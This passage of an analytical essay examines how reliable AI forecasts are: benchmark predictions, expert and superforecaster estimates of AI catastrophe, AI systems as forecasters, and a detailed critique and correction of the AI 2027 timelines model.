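The timing of the comparison also favours Todd's conclusion. Suppose the best score on a test at the end of 2026 will be 60%. A forecast of 30% is proved wrong as soon as a system passes 30%, which may be in the spring, but a forecast of 90% can't be proved wrong until the year ends. A comparison made in October will therefore miss more of the forecasts that were too high. One of them may be Todd's own forecast that the leading AI companies' yearly revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which he now suspects was too high.

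This can't explain the whole pattern, because people also underestimated progress on questions whose deadlines had passed, including the four in the 2022 tournament. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

### What benchmark forecasts miss

Experts made the opposite error, overestimating AI, in an experiment on how useful it was at work. In 2025 METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they already knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and asked outside experts to predict the results. Economists expected AI to reduce the time taken by 39%, and machine-learning experts expected 38%. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but estimated afterwards that it had saved them about 20%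 of their time.

The economists and the machine-learning experts had different training but made almost the same error, so their agreement wasn't good evidence that they were right. However, the trial was small, and it tested the tools of early 2025 on people who needed little help with their own software. In February 2026 METR reported that, in a larger follow-up, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR thought AI probably really saved more time than this, because some programmers were unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment.

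A similar gap between tests and ordinary work still existed in late 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam (2026), compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI had found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Even the rapid-progress scenario AI 2027 underestimated the revenue of the largest AI company. However, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that overall progress had been slower than the scenario predicted.

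Naam and Todd can therefore both be right. Most people underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, but anyone who treats those scores as a measure of what AI can do in an office will expect too much. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, as he and most other forecasters predicted. Recent experience is a reason to believe a machine-learning researcher who says that a system will soon pass a difficult test, even if superforecasters in 2022 would not have believed her. Her record on tests is much weaker evidence for her claims about how quickly the system will change the way people work.

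## What to make of catastrophe estimates that cannot yet be scored

Researchers can score a benchmark forecast within a year or two, but not a forecast that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts at all. Yet catastrophe forecasts are the ones people quote most often in disputes about AI risk.

### The 2022 tournament's long-run estimates

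The extinction medians in the table, 3% and 0.38%, are the two groups' forecasts from the 2022 tournament. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the medians for catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), gives the spread of answers.

| Risk by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
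|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (median) | 12% | 2% |
| AI extinction (median) | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction (middle half of answers) | 0.25% to 12% | almost 0% to 1% |

The AI experts' estimates of extinction risk varied more among themselves than their median differed from the superforecasters'. The middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range, while their median of 3% was eight times the superforecasters' median. At least a quarter of the experts gave a lower estimate than the typical superforecaster. Quoting 3% as the expert view leaves out most of this disagreement.

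The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that their AI estimates partly reflected how dangerous they thought the world was in general.

Four months of argument barely changed either group's views. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried other participants were. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. The pattern would also appear if the most worried participants sincerely expected the danger to come later, so it doesn't prove bias.

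The superforecasters' estimate depended heavily on how capable they expected AI to become. When they assumed that artificial general intelligence, or AI with a similarly large effect, would arrive by 2070, their extinction estimate more than quadrupled. Superforecasters have since come to expect much faster AI progress, so the same people might now give an estimate well above 0.38%.

### Accurate forecasters were no more or less worried

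The tournament's organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to believe. Once 38 questions had resolved, they divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

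The forecasters with the best scores in this tournament were neither less nor more worried than the rest. This undermines a common argument for the sceptics, that better forecasters see less danger, but it doesn't support the other side either.

But the result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. So few questions have resolved that luck must account for much of the difference between participants' scores, which makes real correlations look weaker. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, about the smallest that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from zero. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI, so someone who understood AI unusually well had little chance to show it.

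More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he says so, that will be nine-to-one evidence for the experts' view, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will gain very little, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts 91%.

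### What the LEAP experts said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026, using the same definition of catastrophe as the tournament. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall medians. The panel also answered the questions for two scenarios of progress up to 2030, a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

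| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's published highlights give superforecasters' median estimates for smaller disasters, which worried superforecasters slightly more than experts, but not for catastrophe. The highlights therefore don't show whether the sixfold gap of 2022 still exists or has closed.

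The experts' estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. Part of their uncertainty about catastrophe therefore comes from uncertainty about AI progress, on which forecasters have track records. The rest concerns what happens once advanced AI systems exist. In their written answers, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before any event could kill a tenth of humanity.

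The experts also had to decide which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Some who gave high shares said AI is becoming so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Two people who expect the same pandemic could therefore give different estimates because only one of them would call it an AI catastrophe.

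### Comparing one panel with another

In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and in 2026 the median LEAP expert put it at 5%. The drop could come entirely from surveying different people, so it does not show that experts have become less worried. The tournament's recruiters approached organisations that work on existential risk, while LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists.

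The sound way to find a trend in opinion is to survey the same people each time. When the Forecasting Research Institute measured how LEAP participants' views of AI's importance changed between mid-2025 and spring 2026, it used only those who had answered both times. Among those experts, the share who thought AI would most likely be the technology of the century rose from 38% to 53%. No such comparison exists for the 2022 and 2026 estimates of catastrophe.

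Panels may also define catastrophe differently. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the MIT study counted anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. With a definition that broad, an expert could consistently give both these estimates and LEAP's much lower 0.3% by 2030.

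### Why small probabilities are hard to elicit

Few people have practice telling a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance. In a survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two versions also gave people different examples of probabilities, which may have caused some of the difference.

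One explanation is that people pick a number that sounds unlikely. Percentages mostly describe things that might well happen, such as rain or an election win, so "5%" sounds low. People meet long odds in lotteries, where a chance has to be one in several million to sound low. One of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, because experts had mostly formed their views already and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter a great deal.

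*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, found that between 3% and 6% of the answers to the extinction questions were exactly zero, mostly from superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the person's mind. These participants probably meant "too small to bother with", but that could be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion.

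People also react oddly to catastrophe estimates. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than any estimate they would call optimistic.

### Scoring people on their predictions of each other

Forecasts about 2100 could not be scored in time to reward participants, so the tournament rewarded them for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. In theory, if everyone else is working hard to find the truth, your best guess at their answer is your own best estimate of the truth, so you have a reason to work hard too. In trials on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

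The people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This could have happened even if the sceptics were wrong. Suppose the group's median estimate is 1%, Cara believes 1% and Dev believes 20%, and each assumes that most people think roughly as they do. Cara will predict the group's answers better than Dev, whatever the true risk is, because her own estimate matches the median.

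Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict the group's answers. The first assumption is doubtful where there is little evidence to find. The second has been weaker since 2023, when the institute published the tournament's medians. Entrants to a similar tournament can now start from those figures and adjust them slightly, and the resulting agreement would not be evidence about the risk.

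People can also mistake a prediction of what others will say for a prediction of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a passage with this mistake in LEAP's first report. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched the "rapid" scenario, which isn't the same as giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against using the estimates

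Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to base policy on. They say a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do. But some critics think no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough for this to work. Animal extinctions and industrial accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

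A forecaster can deduce the risk of a catastrophe from a theory. Scientists do this for asteroids. They extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on how technology and governments develop, and nobody has an equally well-tested theory of those.

A forecaster can also point to her record and ask to be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record on elections wouldn't make anyone believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. They also argue that scores barely penalize exaggerating small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. She exaggerates every smaller risk, some of them enormously. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, this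 affects only one forecast in a hundred, and the penalty on each is tiny. They calculate that reliably identifying her as the worse forecaster would take around a trillion forecasts with Brier scores, or about a hundred million with logarithmic scores, which penalize confident mistakes more severely.

These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so differences in luck outweigh the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a similar calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 100,000 questions, of which only the 1,000 or so with probabilities below 1% matter. A tournament made up entirely of rare events could therefore detect this fault, though organising one would be a lot of work. It still wouldn't show that skill at judging floods and bank failures extends to AI.

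They also argue on political grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so an official who restricts AI must be able to justify the risk estimate behind the decision. For that reason they examine only the ways forecasters might overestimate the risk. This is a defensible way to assign the burden of proof, but it doesn't make the risk any lower.

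They also argue that domain experts forecast worse, so anyone who insists on using the estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. This argument is weaker, because in the 2022 tournament the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the experts did better on the AI questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject AI forecasting in general. They think forecasts of benchmarks or economic effects can be useful, and Narayanan co-authored *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

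Harford's more practical objection, in 2026, was that even an accurate number may not help anyone decide what to do. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether mainframes or laptops and game consoles would supply it. He thinks swapping estimates of doom may likewise keep people from discussing how to regulate AI and which harms to prevent.

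### The reply that decisions imply probabilities anyway

A government that restricts AI is acting as if the risk is fairly high, and one that does nothing is acting as if it is low. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that every decision involves an implicit forecast. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute before moving to Metaculus, uses this point to criticize Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk and that good policies would help even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asks how much restrictions would increase the risk, and what range of risks they have in mind. A number would at least let readers see what they mean.

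She also argues that people can learn from how estimates change. In her example, one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%. The first person thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times her stated estimate. If a professional can make this mistake, readers should be wary of anyone's very small probabilities.

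A decision often needs only a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%. The 2022 experts and superforecasters both put the risk far above that, so their disagreement wouldn't matter. If the rule cost $1 trillion, the risk would have to be above 10%. The rule would then be worth its cost at the experts' median of 12% but not at the superforecasters' 2%.

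Hickman is right that officials can't avoid probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify a precise one. The lack of precision hardly matters for measures that impose little burden. An official can't justify more burdensome measures with a forecasting tournament's median, because she needs reasons that she can explain to the people affected.

### AI systems as forecasters

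AI systems are now among the best general forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

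Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, from people working mostly alone, and had extrapolated from there. Good Judgment says superforecasters do better in teams that keep updating their forecasts. It also objected to the questions, which included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and said models may have copied prediction-market prices. When an older model, GPT-4.5, could see those prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

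The institute acknowledges the old baseline and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Another of Good Judgment's points, that professional forecasters on Metaculus had beaten the AI systems by a large margin in every quarterly contest, is out of date. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. A year earlier the lead had been 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

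In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which asks four leading AI models each week for the chance of various disasters and reports the median. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives a short rationale. At launch AIRO put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. All three are higher than the LEAP experts' medians, and the last two are more than twice as high.

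The four models' estimates aren't independent, because two of the models come from OpenAI, two come from Anthropic, and all of them have access to the human estimates already on the web. Their estimates for 2050 still varied considerably, from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The institute also chose the models for their general ability, whereas the systems that matched superforecasters were mostly built for forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks general models are only about six months behind, so this difference may soon disappear.

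### Whether skill on short questions carries over

Nobody has yet shown that forecasters, human or AI, who do well on questions about the next few months also do well on questions about the next 75 years. The available evidence on intermediate cases is discouraging.

Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems had improved since but were still behind the best superforecasters. This weakness matters for catastrophe estimates because each step toward a catastrophe is conditional on the steps before it.

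Policy questions are even harder, because officials want to know what a policy would cause. Suppose forecasters expect more AI accidents in countries that pass strict AI laws. The laws might cause accidents, or governments might pass them because accidents are already common. The institute's researchers are testing whether AI forecasters can tell the difference. They are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

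AI progress is a third case. Alexander says that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. One of his examples is a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. If the best forecasters are this wrong about AI a few months ahead, their record on other subjects is a weak reason to trust their estimate for 2100.

AIRO also forecasts smaller disasters, such as those killing 100,000 people or doing $220 billion of damage, and Harford thinks we might learn something about larger ones from these. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that such data can be extrapolated that far. AI has caused too few deaths to give a reliable trend, and any trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones people fear. Predicting AI-enabled cyberattacks well shows that a forecaster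 understands what attackers can do and how quickly defenders respond, but not that she can tell when a disaster will stop growing.

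## Judging the criticism itself

A critic's forecasting record, good or bad, doesn't settle whether a particular objection is right, so a reader who has looked into what the critic knows still has to judge the criticism. It helps to ask what the criticism attacks, because that determines who can check it and how much changes if it is right.

| What the criticism attacks | Who can check it | What follows if it is right |
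|---|---|---|
| An error in code or arithmetic | Anyone who can rerun the calculation | The result changes, by an amount that the corrected calculation gives |
| An unsupported assumption | A modeller can show how much depends on it; specialists can judge whether it is plausible | The result is a guess to the extent that it depends on the assumption |
| A poor fit to past data | Anyone with the data and the formula | The method is doubtful, unless there is good reason to think conditions have changed |
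| A badly worded question | Any careful reader; a suspected bias needs an experiment | The answers may still mean something, but not what the report claimed |
| The conclusion | People who know the subject | The conclusion is false or less likely, but the critic needs evidence of her own to show it |

Critics who find an error in the code often go on to reject the conclusion too, which needs a separate argument.

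### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 a small group, the AI Futures Project, released AI 2027, a month-by-month story about the near future. In the story, AI takes over programming at a leading company in March 2027, and within a year it is far better than people at every kind of thinking. In the ending the authors thought more likely, it kills nearly everyone in 2030. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP) that they saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for these advances, but their median dates were later.

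The story came with a statistical model that forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions extended the trend in METR's time horizon, measured here at 80% success. The authors started from a horizon of 15 minutes and assumed it would take 4.5 months to double. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while another forecaster on the project thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough.

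In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique almost as long as the authors' own description of the model. titotal claimed no expertise in AI and dealt mainly with the equations, code and data. Lifland checked the draft for factual errors.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The authors gave a 45% weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months. They gave another 45% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the remaining 10% to slower growth. They described the faster curve only in words, so titotal worked out its equation.

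Call the length of the first doubling T, and the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last α. The doublings then take T, T(1 − α), T(1 − α)² and so on, which is a geometric series:

Time for n doublings = T × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

As n increases, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/α. With T = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, that is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so a curve that starts in April 2025 reaches an infinite time horizon around the beginning of 2029. Solving for n gives the horizon H after t months, where H₀ is the starting horizon:

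H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With the authors' numbers, this is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58).

| Doublings | Time horizon, in human working time | Months needed, each doubling 10% shorter | Months needed, every doubling 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 | 23 |
| 10 | 1.5 months | 29 | 45 |
| 20 | 130 years | 40 | 90 |
| 30 | 134,000 years | 43 | 135 |

The shape of the curve matters more than most of the other inputs. Lifland's required horizon was 80 times as long as his colleague's. That difference adds 28 months to the wait on the exponential curve, but less than eight on the faster curve.

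The starting horizon doesn't appear in T/α. If AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks today, the curve would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes and one more month to reach infinity. When a Reddit user tried this starting value in the authors' code, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

titotal thought that such an odd curve needed strong evidence behind it and that the authors had given very little. They had also fixed α at exactly 10% in every simulation, as if they were certain of it.

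### Why the authors kept the curve

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects the nanosecond test. It argues that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also make the first doubling take longer. If the curve is extended backwards in this way, an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds needs about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the objection, but it gives no reason to believe that real progress follows the curve.

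One of their two arguments for faster-than-exponential growth is that METR measures an AI's time horizon in human working time, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential before such an AI can exist.

The other argument is that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take a lot of new knowledge. But a system that can handle a 1,000-year project can already plan, split up the work and correct its mistakes, so it should need little more for a 2,000-year project.

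titotal wasn't persuaded. On the authors' numbers, AI would go from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, and the supply of chips, data and researchers hardly changes in five weeks. The argument from infinity also says little about when growth speeds up. The horizon could double at a steady rate for years and accelerate only near the end, which the authors accept is conceivable, though they don't expect it.

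Lifland relied partly on his own programming experience to set the shape. He estimated how much easier some jumps are than others, without looking at what his answers would imply for the model. Comparing jumps of a few hours with jumps of a few weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. He settled on a median of 8% for the next version of the model, partly because 30% fitted the past badly.

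In his AXRP interview, he said that the difficulty of setting this shape was perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had nevertheless raised his weight on faster-than-exponential growth from 45% to about 90%. A physicist can show that the forecast depends on this assumption, but whether long tasks need few extra skills is a question about AI and programming, and titotal admitted having no experience of AI laboratories.

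The data don't determine which curve is right either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both fit about equally well. By 2030, one had reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible argument about which data to trust, and they put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

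### Running the model backwards

Modellers often test a formula by running it backwards to see whether it gives sensible values for past years. The AI 2027 timelines model assumed that AI speeds up AI research, by a factor of about 1.1 in 2025 and, in Lifland's estimate, 8.5 once superhuman coders exist. When titotal ran it backwards, the factor for 2022 came out at about 0.6. A factor of 1 means AI gives no help, so 0.6 would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down badly, which nobody on the project believed.

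titotal blamed an unjustified equation, but the authors found a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the extra speed, which is 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end. The geometric mean of those is 0.87, and adding back the 1 gives a factor of 1.87. The code therefore had AI speeding up research much too early. Fixing this moved the median date back by nine months.

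titotal had found a real fault and misidentified its cause. The test required no opinion about AI, which is why an outsider could do it as well as anyone.

The fix also weakened another of titotal's objections. In the original code, the faster-than-exponential curve fitted past time horizons poorly. After the fix, it fitted them well, and the exponential curve fitted the earliest ones worse. The authors attributed the good fit largely to luck, since they hadn't checked it before publishing. They also suspected an error in titotal's backward run, because their own run used similar inputs and gave a noticeably better result for the exponential curve.

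A poor fit to the past doesn't always discredit a model. METR's data had shown a doubling about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months since 2024. A model that assumes the faster pace will continue won't fit the earlier years. titotal accepted this as long as forecasters say openly that they are assuming the recent pace will continue, and the authors have since added that to their description.

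### A fitted curve that the simulation didn't use

The authors preferred the second version of their model, which began with the machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench. They fitted a curve to past scores to estimate when AI would match the best human. titotal read the code and found that the simulation never used this estimate and instead used dates each forecaster had entered. The authors replied that the curve had informed those dates, but they agreed that their description was unclear and that the RE-Bench step had little point, and they left it out of their next model.

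(titotal made a mistake here too, by saying that the description had omitted these dates. They were in a table, and titotal apologised.)

Knowledge of the field mattered more in a dispute over how high RE-Bench scores could go. The authors had assumed a ceiling well above the best human performance. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve suggested that AI scores had almost stopped rising. titotal didn't believe this result and offered it as proof that the data couldn't determine the ceiling. The authors defended their guess by pointing to what people had already scored. The best AI score nearly doubled in 2025, so the authors had been right to override the fit.

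### The wrong graph

The AI 2027 website showed a graph of rising time horizons, and two of the authors later posted versions of it to show that new AI systems were keeping up with their prediction. titotal noticed that its caption said each doubling was 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The curve hadn't come from the model. Lifland had drawn a simplified one and run out of time to replace it, and the authors later discovered that a bug had distorted it too.

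The error affected how well the forecast seemed to be doing. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that by early 2026 time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the published graph. Progress looked either on schedule or about a third too slow, depending on which curve a reader used. They correctly point out that the graph had made their forecast look worse than it was, but anyone who checked new results against the graph was still not testing the model.

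### What the corrections did to the forecast

The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and to another critic, Peter Johnson. Their corrections and some smaller fixes by the authors moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These figures are for the simpler version of the model with Lifland's inputs.

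If the effects simply add up, the bug that titotal's test exposed accounts for nine of those 27 months. Most of the change therefore came from elsewhere, much of it presumably from Johnson, who never wrote a long public critique. So the attention a criticism gets is a poor guide to its effect.

titotal called the model bad. The authors thought that revisions of this size were normal in a young field, and said they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely. Both descriptions are defensible. A forecast that moves by more than two years when people check the code was not solid enough to plan around, but a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was still high enough to take seriously.

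### AI 2027's record so far

The scenario's authors grade it by comparing how far each measure has moved with how far they predicted it would move. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are happening half as fast as predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below their prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75%.

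Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as the working figure. They had dropped some of the older predictions, so the 75% is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%. They are also assessing their own work, although they publish the individual predictions and admit to clear misses, including the prediction that the Chinese government would take charge of the country's AI companies in mid-2026.

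The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. They moved later during 2025, but in April 2026 the group reported that AI had improved at programming faster than expected over the previous three to five months. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had been so impressed by a new model that he cut his estimate of the time horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one.

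By August the authors were saying that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon was enough, and people who disagreed about the shape of the curve got vastly different dates. titotal had made the point about the curve 14 months earlier.

The authors now give most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles their speed, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that coding will be fully automated when programmers work 20 times as fast as they would without AI. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. But he also gives 1.04 as a rough lower bound for the current speedup, and starting from there takes nearly nine doublings, or 44 months. The new method still depends heavily on judgement, but at least a lower starting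 point now produces a much later date.

Lifland's own forecast has held up better than the model's. In 2025 his preferred version of the model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030, partly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

### A refuted argument doesn't support the opposite conclusion

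titotal showed that the authors had little evidence for their accelerating curve. It would be easy to conclude that AI would improve slowly, but titotal didn't argue that and declined to offer any dates.

That proved wise. The 80% time horizon was 15 minutes when the model came out in April 2025, and METR published a figure of 3.1 hours in May 2026.

| Assumption | Time horizon after 13 months |
|---|---|
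| Doubles every seven months (METR's long-run trend) | 0.9 hours |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 1.9 hours |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 2.4 hours |
| **METR's result** | **3.1 hours** |

Progress over that year was faster than on any of the three curves, including the one that titotal had criticised. This doesn't vindicate that curve, because METR revised its set of tasks in between and a single result can't distinguish accelerating growth from fast but steady growth. But anyone who expected the seven-month trend because of the critique would have been wrong by a factor of more than three.

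Suppose a reader gave a 20% chance to a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, then read the AI 2027 model and went up to 40%. If she learns that the model is worthless, she should go back to 20%. She has no reason to drop to 5%, because her original estimate didn't depend on the model. She might go slightly below 20% if able people had searched for a good argument for years and this was the best they could find. That hardly applies here, since the authors also had other reasons for their forecast, including the views of researchers inside AI companies.

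Errors can also make a forecast too late. Correcting some inputs to an earlier model of AI progress, by the researcher Tom Davidson, reportedly moved its median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. Someone who hears only that a model "had serious errors" can't tell whether correcting them made the forecast earlier or later.

The authors' defence had a similar gap. They argued that theirs was one of the best timelines models available and that the alternative was intuition alone. That may well be true, but the model could still be too weak to change anyone's mind.

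### The LEAP question about rapid progress

Surveys can go wrong before anyone analyses the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23% of the panel, but the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of it.

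In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of short AI timelines, noticed that the institute had asked for a forecast of vote shares and reported the answers as probabilities. As Bouchard points out, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning; his chance might be 90%.

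titotal later explained the error with an example. A forecaster believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she thinks the panel is 90% likely to say so. If it isn't, she thinks there is still a 20% chance that the panel will call it rapid. Her probability that the panel says "rapid" is:

(0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20) = 0.36

So her answer is 36%, although her own estimate is 23%. The calculation is the same if 90% and 20% are the shares of the panel she expects to vote for "rapid", an interpretation closer to what the institute asked.

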